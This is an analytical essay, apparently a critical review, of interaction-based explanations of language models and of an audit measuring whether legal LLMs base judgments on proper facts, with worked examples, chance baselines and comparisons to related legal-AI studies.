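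Ren and colleagues do not call interactions the final explanation of a network, and they include distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning among the problems not yet solved using interactions.

Interactions that recur across inputs are more likely to reflect something the model has learned. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which Li and Zhang found that the salient interactions of different samples from the same category overlapped considerably. In a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes, a light and a front wheel together usually raised the score for "motorbike", while a front wheel with two parts of the frame usually lowered it. An effect that keeps its sign across many motorbikes is unlikely to be random, but it could still be a side effect of masking, because the same baseline may distort every sample in the same way.

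The evidence from language is thinner. Shen and colleagues measured only partial overlap, 0.42 to 0.57, between the interactions for near-paraphrases. Ren and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if each sample had its own set of interactions, the network would have to encode an extremely large number of patterns. This makes it plausible that some interactions recur across samples, but they don't specify how many patterns would be too many, and a model with billions of parameters may hold a great many.

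### Masked prompts and ordinary text

Every effect is calculated from prompts that nobody would write. Of the 1,024 versions of a case, 638 have at least half of the chosen phrases masked. The model was not trained on text with such gaps, so its score for "assault" may partly reflect the strange input.

This problem is worst for the simplest AND interactions. If we ignore the split into AND and OR parts, the AND effect of a single phrase depends on two prompts, each with at least nine phrases masked. The AND effect of a pair depends on four prompts, each with at least eight phrases masked. The OR effects of single phrases and pairs depend on prompts with at most two phrases masked, which are much closer to ordinary text.

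The strongest effect in SaulLM's explanation of the punching case is the AND effect of "threw a punch". It measures what the phrase does when the other nine phrases are masked. In the complete story, the phrase's effect is instead the sum of this AND effect, the effects of all other AND interactions that include the phrase, and its own OR effect. A researcher can measure this sum directly by masking only "threw a punch", which leaves a far more natural prompt.

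Chen and colleagues defend masking as common practice, noting that LIME, KernelSHAP and other well-known attribution methods also score many masked versions of an input, often with fewer than 16 phrases. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies to those methods too.

A more substantial reply from Ren and colleagues is that models often have to work with partly hidden inputs, and a well-trained one should lose confidence gradually as more of the input disappears. This is convincing for photographs, where one object often covers another, but less so for text, because people often omit facts but rarely leave gaps in their sentences. Still, the average score rose steadily as fewer words were masked in 85% to 90% of the selected sentences, which counts against the idea that masking simply confuses the models. Scores on individual masked prompts could still be odd, and those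 scores determine the interactions.

### The choice of baseline and phrases

The trained baseline's contribution to the sparsity that Chen and colleagues report depends on how many prompts share a vector. An embedding in a seven-billion-parameter model typically consists of several thousand numbers, more than the 1,024 scores of one prompt, so a vector trained for a single prompt could fit it very closely. A vector shared by a hundred prompts could fit each one much less closely.

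In their study of OPT-1.3B, Shen and colleagues masked words with an ordinary padding token and still found most effects near zero. This supports sparsity in general, but it doesn't validate any particular interaction on a list. As with the simple product of two inputs, changing the baseline can change which interactions appear, so two baselines might give short lists of different phrases.

Chen and colleagues shortened real cases to their most informative details. In some, they inserted words that should not matter, such as expressions of emotion or a person's occupation, to see whether the models would use them. They explained only cases that the model had judged correctly. These choices are sensible for finding hidden flaws, but they make the cases unrepresentative, so the figure of 0.5% may not hold for unedited court documents.

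In reply, Chen and colleagues say that researchers can choose units of any size, from words to paragraphs, that attribution methods can identify the important ones in advance, and that 10 to 12 units are usually enough. The random selection by Lou and colleagues is better evidence, because their curves fall steeply without help from experts. As with the baseline, this supports the claim that interactions are few, but it doesn't show whether a different choice of ten phrases would lead to the same conclusions about the model.

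Arithmetic alone also guarantees some of the sparsity. There are about twice as many AND and OR effects as scores, so there is always an exact explanation that sets at least half of the 2,046 effects to zero, even if the scores are random.

However, the surplus can't fully explain why the lists are short. Lists of 10 or even 150 interactions are far shorter than 1,023, though researchers shorten them by dropping effects that are small rather than zero. Ren and colleagues also found short lists using only AND interactions, which avoid the surplus because the scores determine every effect, apart from the 4% correction. The surplus matters more for the content of an explanation, since several AND-OR explanations can have the same total strength but include different interactions.

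### Controls that would help

All the sparsity measurements above come from Zhang's own group, so it would be valuable for other researchers to repeat them. The most useful addition would be a comparison with scores that have no structure. A researcher could shuffle a prompt's 1,024 scores among its masked versions and run the same program on them to see how sparse the result is.

A language model with random weights would be a stricter comparison. Its output may change smoothly as words are removed, which could yield few interactions even though it has learned nothing. If trained and untrained models had equally sparse interactions, sparsity would not be a sign of learned patterns, and the argument for interactions would have to be based on which phrases they contain.

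Researchers could find out which interactions depend on the masking by repeating the extraction with a padding token, an average embedding and several separately trained vectors. They could then trust the interactions that keep their sign and roughly their strength. They could also run this test with different selections of phrases, as long as every selection includes the phrases whose interactions they are comparing.

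Researchers would still need natural rewording to connect masked prompts to ordinary text. Chen and colleagues partly did this when they replaced one occupation with another in otherwise identical cases and found that some judgments changed. A fuller test of the interaction between "chased" and "with an axe" would use four complete stories: Andy chases Charlie with an axe, chases him empty-handed, talks to him while holding an axe, or talks to him empty-handed. The explanation predicts how the score for "assault" should differ between the corresponding masked prompts, and the four stories would show whether those differences also appear in text that a person might write.

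## How is a legal judgment audited, and how much of it rests on the right facts?

Chen and colleagues audit a judgment by extracting the interactions behind it and comparing them with legal experts' labels for the phrases. They argue that this is more efficient than searching a usually accurate model's answers for a few mistakes. Their main measure is the reliable ratio, the share of total interaction strength that is a proper ground for the judgment according to the labels.

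### Models and cases

The audit covers two general-purpose models and two legal ones.

| Model | Parameters | Background | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 14 billion | general-purpose | all five |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | a Qwen model further trained on text from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | all five |
| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | trained on English legal texts | two English |
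| BAI-Law-13B | 13 billion | further trained on Chinese legal texts | three Chinese |

The English datasets are a set of European Court of Human Rights cases from the LexGLUE benchmark and the "Learned Hand" crime set from the LegalBench benchmark. Of the Chinese datasets, CAIL2018 is for predicting judgments, LeCaRD is for finding similar cases and LEVEN is for detecting events in legal texts. Chen and colleagues give the exact wording of their question only for CAIL2018, where they ask for the charge in one word, although the DeepSeek model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers.

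Chen and colleagues took 100 cases at random for each task, and the two senior experts chose ten phrases in each. With 1,024 masked versions per case, the 15 combinations of model and dataset required about 1.5 million scores. Chen and colleagues also say that experts selected simple and uncontroversial cases, so the random sample presumably came from a pool the experts had already filtered.

A closer comparison of the two legal models uses cases from CAIL2018. Chen and colleagues shortened these cases, inserted emotions and occupations, and translated the text into English for SaulLM. The insertions directly affect the ratio, because a case with more irrelevant phrases gives a model more opportunities to use one.

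This comparison includes only judgments that the models got right. That suits the aim of finding bad reasons behind correct answers, but it means the comparison can't test whether wrong judgments have lower ratios than correct ones, as they should if a low ratio indicates poor reasoning.

### Labelling the phrases

Each phrase gets one of three labels, which apply to one defendant and one judgment:

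- Relevant phrases are the direct reason for the judgment.
- Irrelevant phrases describe circumstances or feelings that are not a direct reason for it.
- Forbidden phrases look important but must not influence this judgment, usually because they describe what someone else did.

In the case of Andy's axe and Bob's shovel, the phrases relevant to judging Andy are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". "Morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant. "Hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" are forbidden because they concern Bob, though they would presumably be the relevant phrases in a judgment on him.

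Sixteen people who worked in law or were studying it labelled the phrases, and the majority vote decided each label. They had between two and twelve years of experience, and three had been criminal trial judges for more than eight years. Chen and colleagues publish the votes for three cases, which contain 30 phrases in total. The panel was unanimous on 21 of them, and its closest split was 13 to 3. In one of the 13–3 votes, three people considered "hit" relevant to the judgment on Andy, even though Bob did the hitting.

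The agreement is good, but these are three easy cases, and there are no such figures for the others. The standard of a "direct reason" is also narrower than what a court may consider. Chen and colleagues discuss a stabbing "during a conflict" and label that phrase irrelevant to a judgment of murder, because the conflict only influenced what the defendant did. But in many legal systems, provocation can reduce murder to a lesser offence. The audit would therefore fault a model for considering the conflict, even though a lawyer might consider it too.

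### From labels to a ratio

An AND effect is reliable if its set includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise the whole effect is unreliable. For OR interactions, Chen and colleagues divide the effect equally among the phrases, as the Shapley value does, and count the relevant phrases' shares as reliable.

The reliable ratio is then

(strength of reliable AND effects + strength of the reliable portions of OR effects) / (strength of all salient effects).

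An invented case shows how this works. "On Monday, Dana took a radio from a shop and hid it under her coat. Outside, Evan broke a window." The judgment on Dana is "theft". "Took a radio" and "hid it" are relevant, "on Monday" is irrelevant, and "broke a window" is forbidden. Suppose there are five salient interactions:

| Interaction | Effect | Reliable strength | Unreliable strength |
|---|---|---|---|
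| AND: "took a radio" | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AND: "on Monday", "took a radio" | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND: "broke a window" | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| AND: "took a radio", "broke a window" | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| OR: "on Monday", "hid it" | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | +3.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The reliable ratio is 3.0 / 5.0, or 60%.

### The result

Chen and colleagues compare the four models' ratios on each dataset and conclude that none of the models relied enough on proper grounds. Specialised legal training did not solve the problem. They write that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect justifications, but the ratio weights interactions by strength, so they actually found that over half of the interaction strength was unreliable. The two shares can differ. In Dana's case, 60% of the strength is reliable, but only 50% of the interactions are.

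They use the audit to warn other researchers with enough examples, not to rank models, because they consider the interactions of current models too flawed for a meaningful comparison of quality.

Both legal models judged eight cases that were not about occupations, and the 16 resulting ratios vary widely, from 31.9% to 87.1%. They average 54%, with eight above one half and eight below. This is slightly better than the result for the datasets, even though Chen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate faults.

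Chen and colleagues also measured the interaction strength at each order, and show results for Qwen on two datasets and DeepSeek on two others. Low-order interactions dominated in all four, both among all interactions and among the reliable ones. They infer that the models guess from a few local phrases instead of weighing all the facts, and they extend this to a claim about long reasoning.

An earlier version of the study, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), treats low-order interactions as a good sign. It says that a well-trained legal model tends to use them, whereas an overfitted one, which has learned the peculiarities of its training examples, relies more on high-order interactions. It criticises BAI-Law for having higher-order interactions than SaulLM. This view is based on an earlier finding by Zhang's group that low-order interactions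 are more likely to recur in new data.

Both interpretations are plausible, and the order of an interaction doesn't show which is correct. "Threw a punch" is a single phrase and a good reason for a judgment of assault. Since the experts picked straightforward cases, a model that reasoned well might also need only a few phrases at a time. Cases where the right judgment depends on combining four or five facts would be a better test.

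### What ratio would chance produce?

Chen and colleagues don't say what ratio a model would get by chance, so "over half unreliable" may be less alarming than it sounds. The chance ratio can be worked out for any case by counting. The Andy and Bob case has four relevant phrases, two irrelevant and four forbidden. A model that spread its strength evenly over these ten single phrases would have a ratio of 40%. If it instead spread its strength evenly over the 45 possible pairs as AND interactions, the ratio would be 31%, because 15 pairs contain no forbidden phrase and 14 of those include at least one relevant phrase.

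The same count gives very different results for the case in which Andy punches Bob, which has four relevant phrases, six irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones:

| Interactions with evenly spread strength | Andy and Bob (4 relevant, 2 irrelevant, 4 forbidden) | Punching case (4 relevant, 6 irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| AND, single phrases | 40% | 40% |
| AND, pairs | 31% | 67% |
| AND, three phrases | 17% | 83% |
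| AND, four phrases | 7% | 93% |
| OR, any order | 40% | 40% |

An AND effect is unreliable if its set of phrases includes a forbidden one, and a larger set is more likely to include one. In a case with no forbidden phrases, an effect is reliable if its set includes a relevant phrase, which is also more likely in a larger set. A ratio of 60% would therefore be good in one case and mediocre in another, so comparing ratios between cases with different mixtures of labels is misleading.

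The two legal models did poorly on the Andy and Bob case compared with these figures. SaulLM's ratio was 41.5% and BAI-Law's was 44.5%, hardly better than evenly spread single phrases would give. In the punching case, both had a ratio of about 77%, well above the 40% to 67% that chance would give for single phrases and pairs. This fits the suspicion that the models detect violence but are bad at tracking who committed it.

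A crude scorer that ignores who was responsible can beat both models on Andy and Bob. Eight of the ten phrases describe the attacks or their consequences, and four of these are relevant to Andy. If the scorer gave one point to each of the eight, its ratio would be 50%.

Readers can't calculate the chance level for the overall result because the paper doesn't give the numbers of relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases for every case. Chen and colleagues could estimate it by shuffling the labels among the ten phrases of each case, recomputing the ratio, and repeating this many times. This would need no further model runs because the interactions would stay the same. If the real ratios were clearly higher than the shuffled ones, the models would be favouring the right facts, even with a ratio below one half.

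### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio uses absolute values, so it ignores whether an effect raises or lowers the score. If "threw a punch" lowered the score for "assault", its effect would still count as reliable. The 2024 version says that negative effects may support other possible correct judgments, and that reliable interactions "may not always be correct". The 2026 paper omits these caveats.

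Summing absolute values also makes it hard to tell how much the unreliable effects influence the judgment. In Dana's case, "broke a window" lowers the score by 0.8, and its combination with "took a radio" raises it by 0.7. In the full story, Evan's act therefore changes Dana's score by only −0.1, so the model almost ignores it. But the two effects add 1.5 to the unreliable strength, three-quarters of the total. Chen and colleagues report that offsetting effects are common, so such effects could account for much of what they call unreliable.

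A simpler measure that would address this is the change in score when a researcher masks all the forbidden phrases and nothing else. The scores with and without this masking are already among the 1,024. The 2024 version says that removing "death" and "with a shovel" would significantly affect SaulLM's confidence in its judgment on Andy, but gives no figure.

The rule for AND effects is lenient towards irrelevant phrases. It counts "On Monday" and "took a radio" together as fully reliable, although the day has nothing to do with theft. This can hide bias. In a robbery case, changing the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer led SaulLM to answer "not mentioned" instead of "robbery". Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to a weaker interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", but the rule counts that interaction as reliable because "belongings" is relevant.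 The overall ratio rose from 81.4% to 84.0% when the answer became wrong.

The ratio also depends on the split between AND and OR effects, which the scores don't fully determine. If two phrases each add 1 to the score independently, the scores can be explained equally well by two single-phrase effects of 1 or by an OR interaction and an AND interaction of 1 each. When one phrase is relevant and the other forbidden, the single-phrase effects give a ratio of 50%. The OR and AND interactions give 25%, because only half of the OR effect and none of the AND effect count as reliable. If the second phrase is irrelevant instead of forbidden, the AND effect counts in full and the 25% becomes 75%. The ratio therefore needs a margin of uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues don't provide.

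The ratio is defined only over salient interactions. Including the weak ones, which have a large total strength in the punching case, could raise or lower it, depending on the labels. High-order AND effects would mostly count as reliable in the punching case and as unreliable in the case of Andy and Bob.

### Different labels, different ratios

Two of the cases have quite different ratios in the 2024 and 2026 versions of the study:

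| Case | Model | Ratio in 2024 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy and Bob | SaulLM | 21.5% | 41.5% |
| Andy and Bob | BAI-Law | 22.6% | 44.5% |
| Punching case | SaulLM | 71.5% | 76.9% |
| Punching case | BAI-Law | 61.2% | 77.0% |

The models probably didn't change, because the individual effects that both versions quote are the same. For example, "with a shovel" has an effect of 0.93 in SaulLM in both. At least one label did change. "Causing" was labelled irrelevant in the punching case in 2024, but all 16 people on the panel called it relevant in 2026. Relabelling could also explain the near-doubling for Andy and Bob, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

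The 2024 version mentions no panel, and its authors seem to have labelled the phrases themselves. Six other cases have the same ratios in both versions. Either the panel reproduced the original labels for all 60 phrases, or these cases kept their old labels.

The new labels made the models look better, but they may still be right, since a panel of lawyers is a better authority than a group of computer scientists. Even so, if relabelling can double a ratio, the exact percentages deserve little weight. Reporting the ratio separately for each annotator's labels would show how much it depends on the annotator.

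### Using the ratio in training

Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to use interactions to improve a model, such as training two models together and penalising them for having different interactions on the same input. The idea is that sound patterns tend to recur across models, while unreliable high-order ones often appear in only one. The penalty would not remove faults that both models share. For example, "death" has a strong effect on the judgment of Andy in both SaulLM and BAI-Law, so the penalty might leave that effect in place.

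They also suggest changes to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example answers. Developers could use the audit to find weaknesses and then write examples that target them, such as cases that differ only in occupation. They could also give more weight to examples that the model answers correctly but with a low reliable ratio, so that training focuses on cases where the model is right for the wrong reasons.

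Their last proposals concern reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers. Developers could include the reliable ratio in the reward, or penalise the model when its choice of the next token greatly increases the influence of unreliable interactions.

The paper reports no experiment with these proposals. One obstacle is that computing the ratio for 10,000 training examples with ten phrases each would require about 10 million model runs and 100,000 labels. Developers would also have to recompute the interactions as the model changed. Counterfactual examples are the most practical option, because developers could write them once and use them in ordinary training.

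Rewarding the ratio directly is riskier, because a model could raise it without reasoning any better. Suppose training increases the effect of "took a radio" in Dana's case by 6 and adds an AND interaction of −6 between "took a radio" and "hid it". The score for the full story stays the same, and so does the influence of Evan's window. But the reliable strength rises from 3 to 15 and the total from 5 to 17, so the ratio rises from 60% to 88%.

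### Older models and newer ones

The audited models are small and no longer recent. BAI-Law dates from 2023, SaulLM and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the DeepSeek model from early 2025. The legal models were also not especially accurate. The 2024 version cites a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the possible answers) of 61% for SaulLM on a version of LegalBench, which is better than the 52% to 55% of comparable Mistral models but far from expert performance. SaulLM got 41% on a set of professional law questions. BAI-Law's developers had not published an accuracy figure. It would not be surprising if models at this level often relied on the wrong facts, and the result may not hold for much stronger models.

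*AR-Bench* (2026) tests 14 models on reviewing court decisions for errors, using 8,700 annotated decisions, and finds serious limitations in their ability to spot misapplied law. As in the problem of Andy and Bob, a model has to check whether a judgment fits the facts, but the benchmark scores the model's answers and does not examine interactions.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, test five models on legal entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a legal text. They ask whether strong performance reflects real logical inference or only rules of thumb. The models either answer directly or use formal logic, and in one set-up a separate program, the Z3 solver, carries out the logical inference. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, study how OpenAI's GPT 5.4 reasons when it forecasts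 the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. They vary how strongly the prompt suggests what legally meaningful reasoning looks like.

An interaction-based audit of GPT 5.4 would be difficult for outsiders, because masking a phrase means replacing its embeddings inside the model. OpenAI could do it, and independent researchers could audit large models whose weights are public. Cases from the European Court of Human Rights would be a natural choice, since the results could be compared with those of the 2026 audit, which also used them.

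## Which wrong word combinations did the legal audit find?

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of fault: a model judges one person by what another did, lets someone's occupation affect the charge, or gives weight to emotional wording. They illustrate each kind with individual cases and list the strongest effects. Many of the strongest faulty effects come from single phrases rather than combinations.

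### Another person's acts

Both legal models judged Andy correctly in the case of the axe and the shovel. SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law "intentional injury", a charge under Chinese law. These are some of the single-phrase effects on SaulLM's score for "assault":

| Phrase | Whose act or its result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy's | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob's | +0.93 |
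| "injuring" | Bob's | +0.19 |
| "death" | Bob's | −1.04 |

If the answer is a single token, an effect of +0.93 multiplies that token's odds by 2.5, and an effect of −1.04 divides them by 2.8. The shovel is the clearest example of a right answer with a wrong reason, because it supports "assault" about twice as strongly as the injury Andy caused does. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model tends to memorise weapons and other striking words alongside judgments, instead of working out who did what.

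"Death" lowers the score of the correct answer, "assault", so it can't be a reason why the model reached it. A death probably makes a more serious charge more likely, which leaves less probability for "assault". Two other cases support this explanation. When Andy punches Bob in the head and Bob later dies, "died" raises SaulLM's score for "manslaughter" by 2.05. When Andy kills Bob with a kitchen knife, "died" raises the score for "first-degree murder" by 2.42. Computing the effects on "murder" in the original case would test the explanation directly. If it is right, "death" should have a large positive effect there.

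Associating death with graver charges is sensible, but the association shouldn't apply to Andy, who didn't kill anyone. BAI-Law also seems to misapply it. "Death" lowers its score for "intentional injury" by 0.43 in the case of Andy and Bob, and "died" lowers it by 0.39 in the case where Andy's punches killed Bob. This pattern would occur if the model's scores depended on whether someone died but not on who caused the death, though two cases aren't enough to confirm that. The reliable ratio counts the effect of "death" as unreliable and that of "died" as reliable, although both lower the score of a correct answer.

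The shovel's effect of +0.93 comes from prompts in which the other nine phrases are masked. The remaining text describes two defendants who deceived Charlie and did something unknown to him, with a shovel involved. A careful reader who had to guess Andy's crime from this might also think of violence, so the +0.93 could partly reflect a reasonable guess about missing facts. Such a guess matters less once the facts are there. The three effects of Bob's phrases in the table also add up to only +0.08, though larger combinations and OR interactions contribute as well.

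The law is also less clear-cut than the labels. Andy and Bob deceived Charlie together and then both attacked him, and many legal systems can hold joint attackers responsible for each other's acts. The short account leaves unclear whether they had a common plan. This may be why a few annotators considered "hit" or "death" relevant to Andy. The case would be a cleaner test if Bob were a stranger who happened to attack Charlie later that day.

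In three further cases of this kind, the two legal models' ratios range from 31.9% to 67.8%. In one of these cases, Andy has stolen Bob's belongings, and when they argue about it, Bob stabs him with a folding knife. The word "stabbed" raises BAI-Law's score for the judgment that Andy committed theft by 0.30, about a third of the effect of "stolen" (0.92). This increase is hard to defend on any reading of the law.

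### The victim's occupation

In the main occupation case, two men with a knife follow Andy down a dark road and rob him as he walks home alone from work late on a Wednesday night. Chen and colleagues gave Andy five occupations and asked SaulLM what crime the two men had committed. The table shows the effects on SaulLM's score for "robbery".

| Andy's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Effect of the occupation alone | Effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" together | Reliable ratio |
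|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | "Robbery" | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| lawyer | "Robbery" | 0.13 | 0.19 at most | 82.6% |
| policeman | "Robbery" | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| programmer | "Not mentioned" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |
| volunteer | "Not mentioned" | not listed | 0.06 | 84.0% |

The story never mentions a charge, so "not mentioned" is literally accurate as an ending to the prompt's last sentence, "The specific charge is". It is neither an acquittal nor a different charge. SaulLM apparently switched between naming the crime and looking for a charge in the text, but the victim's job shouldn't affect which one it does.

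Chen and colleagues attribute the different answers to interactions that contain the occupation. This explanation fits the volunteer, for whom the three-phrase effect falls from 0.22 to 0.06, but not the programmer. Being a programmer supports "robbery" slightly more than being a judge does and clearly more than being a lawyer does, yet the answer changed for the programmer and not for the lawyer.

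The effects can't explain the switch because they concern only one of the two answers. A model that picks the more probable answer outputs "robbery" as long as "robbery" is more probable than "not mentioned". Suppose "robbery" has a score of −0.5 (a probability of 38%) for both the lawyer and the programmer. If "not mentioned" has a score of −0.7 (33%) for the lawyer and −0.3 (43%) for the programmer, the answer changes from "robbery" to "not mentioned" even though the score for "robbery" stays the same.

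Explaining the margin between the two answers would be better. The answers differ starting at the first token, so a researcher could measure the margin as the logarithm of the ratio between those two tokens' probabilities. The margin is positive when "robbery" is more probable and negative when "not mentioned" is more probable. Universal matching holds for any score, so the interaction effects would add up exactly to the margin. Comparing the lawyer's and the programmer's effects would then show which interactions made it negative. This would require no more runs than before, because the model computes probabilities for all possible next tokens at once.

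BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations, although the effect of the occupation varied more. The effect was 0.29 for the judge and 0.11 for the policeman, with reliable ratios of 78.9% and 87.1%, respectively. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of occupation bias. The occupation does influence the score, but it did not change the answer here.

One story is too little evidence that SaulLM generally treats crimes against legal professionals as more serious. It answered "robbery" for exactly the three law-related occupations out of five, but three such answers assigned at random would fall on those three one time in ten.

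The phrase "a day's work" gets less attention in this case, but on its own it raises SaulLM's score for "robbery" by 0.55 to 0.67, roughly three to five times as much as the occupations listed. All 16 annotators called the phrase irrelevant. Either the model oddly associates the phrase with robbery, or masking the text around it makes it look more important than it is in a complete story.

Three more cases vary something about the defendant, and their ratios range from 30.1% to 63.7%:

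- A man steals a package from a postal warehouse. SaulLM answers "larceny" if he is a lawyer and "theft" if he is a programmer. Larceny is a form of theft, so this is a change of wording more than of judgment.
- A man tricks someone with a false offer of help with a bank loan. SaulLM answers "fraud" whether he works in telephone service or is a volunteer. But "telephone service" alone raises the score by 1.01, almost as much as "tricked" (1.13). The model may have learned this from reports of telephone scams, but it is no evidence against a particular defendant.
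- A man hits someone with a wooden pickaxe. BAI-Law answers "intentional injury" whether he is a miner or a former thief, and the ratio barely changes (40.1% and 41.3%).

Although the answer stayed the same, the second case is the most convincing evidence of bias in this group, because the effect is large and in the direction a stereotype would predict.

### Emotional wording

Chen and colleagues added emotional language to real cases to test whether it affects a judgment. In the punching case, "dissatisfaction and anger quickly spread" before Andy and Bob fight, and Andy throws his punch "in anger and unwillingness". "Dissatisfaction" alone raises SaulLM's score for "assault" by 0.30, more than a third of the effect of "threw a punch". "Anger" adds 0.07. The corresponding effects in BAI-Law are weaker, at 0.08 for "suddenly became tense" and 0.03 for "anger", compared with 0.34 for the punch.

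"Dissatisfaction" has the same problem as "shovel". When the fight, the punch and the coma are all masked, the story still mentions that Andy insulted Bob, and spreading dissatisfaction makes it more likely that a fight followed. This doesn't show that the word affects the model's output much when the punch is unmasked.

Across the four cases with added emotional wording, the two models' ratios range from 32.6% to 87.1%:

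| Case | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|
| Punch during a fight | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Killing with a kitchen knife | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud against a man who wants easy money | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft of money through a mobile phone | 38.1% | 32.6% |

Emotional wording seems to do limited harm in the violent cases. In the killing case, "extremely violent" raises SaulLM's score for "first-degree murder" by 0.41 and "viciously" raises it by 0.22, but "died" outweighs both many times over. The ratios for fraud and theft are much lower, partly because of emotional wording and partly because the ratio counts every irrelevant phrase against the model, including non-emotional ones such as "mobile phone", which has an effect of 0.85 in BAI-Law. Some of these phrases arguably shouldn't count against it.

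### Disputed labels

Fraud consists largely of deceiving someone to get their money, so phrases about deception should be relevant to it. Chen and colleagues count "falsely claimed" as a proper ground in one fraud case, where Andy offers to clear Bob's criminal record. Its effect of 4.09 is the strongest they list for SaulLM in that case. But they count the effect of "false information" as unreliable in the case of the man who wants easy money. They also count the effect of "by falsely promising" as unreliable in the bank loan case, where it raises SaulLM's score by 0.60 or 0.84, depending on the occupation.

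No clear legal principle explains this. The other phrases may be redundant because "defraud" and "tricked" already express the deception, but they would still be reasons. "Falsely claimed" would be just as redundant, since that story also contains "defrauded". Counting all three as relevant would raise the ratios of the two cases with the stricter labels. Chen and colleagues don't publish the annotators' votes for these cases, so it is unclear whether the panel was divided.

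A label can also be right for one answer and wrong for another. In the case that ends with the folding knife, Andy had stolen from Bob and threatened him. BAI-Law answered "theft", to which a threat is irrelevant. SaulLM answered "robbery", which is roughly theft by force or threat. In SaulLM, "threatened" and "stolen" together raise the score by 0.46, while "threatened" alone lowers it by 0.22. A model that applies the definition of robbery correctly should combine the two facts this way. Yet the audit labels the effect of "threatened" alone unreliable for SaulLM, just as it would for "theft".

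Most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, and a person's feelings can be evidence of it. The audit nevertheless treats "greed" as irrelevant in the theft case, where the English text describes Andy as "motivated by greed". In the Chinese text that BAI-Law read, the corresponding phrase means "the desire to steal". It raises the model's score for "theft" by 1.17, the strongest effect listed for that case. Because the Chinese phrase describes an intention to steal, it is a reasonable ground for a judgment of theft, and the label "irrelevant" suits the English translation better than the original.

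The annotators disagreed about whether feelings were relevant. "Anger" appears twice in the punching case, first describing the mood between the two men and then describing Andy as he throws the punch. None of the 16 annotators considered the first use relevant, but three considered the second relevant. They also split 13 to 3 on "unwillingness" in the same sentence as the second use. The minority may have been thinking of intent or provocation. Anger is a weaker ground for provocation here than it might be elsewhere, because Andy had insulted Bob.

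The ratios in the fraud and theft cases are therefore low partly because the labels are narrow. The shovel is still not a valid ground for judging Andy's bite, and telephone work is still not evidence of fraud.

### Changing the facts and watching the verdict

A more common way to look for legal bias is to change a fact that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's answer changes. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) varied 65 factors, such as the defendant's sex or wealth and the level of the court, in 1,100 Chinese judicial documents to produce 177,100 versions. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants. With randomness in the models' output set to a minimum, changing a factor altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average.

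Hu and colleagues distinguish this inconsistency from bias, which they define as a systematic shift in one direction. Fourteen of the 15 models in their main analysis had more statistically significant shifts than chance would explain. When a defendant's sex mattered, for example, models generally gave women lighter sentences. SaulLM's changing answers to the robbery story show inconsistency, but it would take many stories with the same occupations to show bias.

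They also avoided disputed labels by excluding crimes such as accepting bribes when testing for occupation bias, because a defendant's occupation may be legally relevant to the charge. Chen and colleagues could similarly leave out phrases whose relevance is disputed, or report the ratio with and without them.

A model's answer can change even when the facts stay the same. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". The judgment was the same for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. This is a severe test, because some wordings contained negations, which language models often handle badly. Still, the result suggests rephrasing the question as a control for the occupation case. If that also turns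 "robbery" into "not mentioned", the model was already close to the boundary between the two answers, and the occupation may have been just one of many small changes that could change its answer.

Evidence on emotional influence is mixed. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, and the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. The human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was defiant. GPT-4o decided the case 100 times and followed precedent, with no significant difference between the remorseful and defiant defendants.

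The labels are disputable here too. Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked the required state of mind, which would make sympathy at least partly relevant.

Posner and Saran's experiment also shows why stated reasons are a poor substitute for this kind of test. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When GPT-4o was told to take sympathy into account, it still didn't. Precedent stopped having a clear effect on its decisions, yet it cited precedent in 89% of its explanations.

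Models look more impressionable in other set-ups. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) has models play jurors with different profiles and read emotionally persuasive statements from defendants. It reports that early impressions persist, that a defendant's statement can help or hurt, and that ideology and affinity drive decisions. The role of juror may encourage such responses more than the role of appeal judge.

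In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of public opinion instead. They asked five models to set compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes, with and without figures on social media reactions to such issues. With the figures, awards from farui-plus, the most sensitive model, rose from an average of 85% above the real ones to 287% above. Those from DeepSeek V2.5 rose from 40% above to 48% above. However, the figures replaced the judicial context in the original prompt, which had told the models to decide strictly by labour law, so some of the increase may come from losing that instruction.

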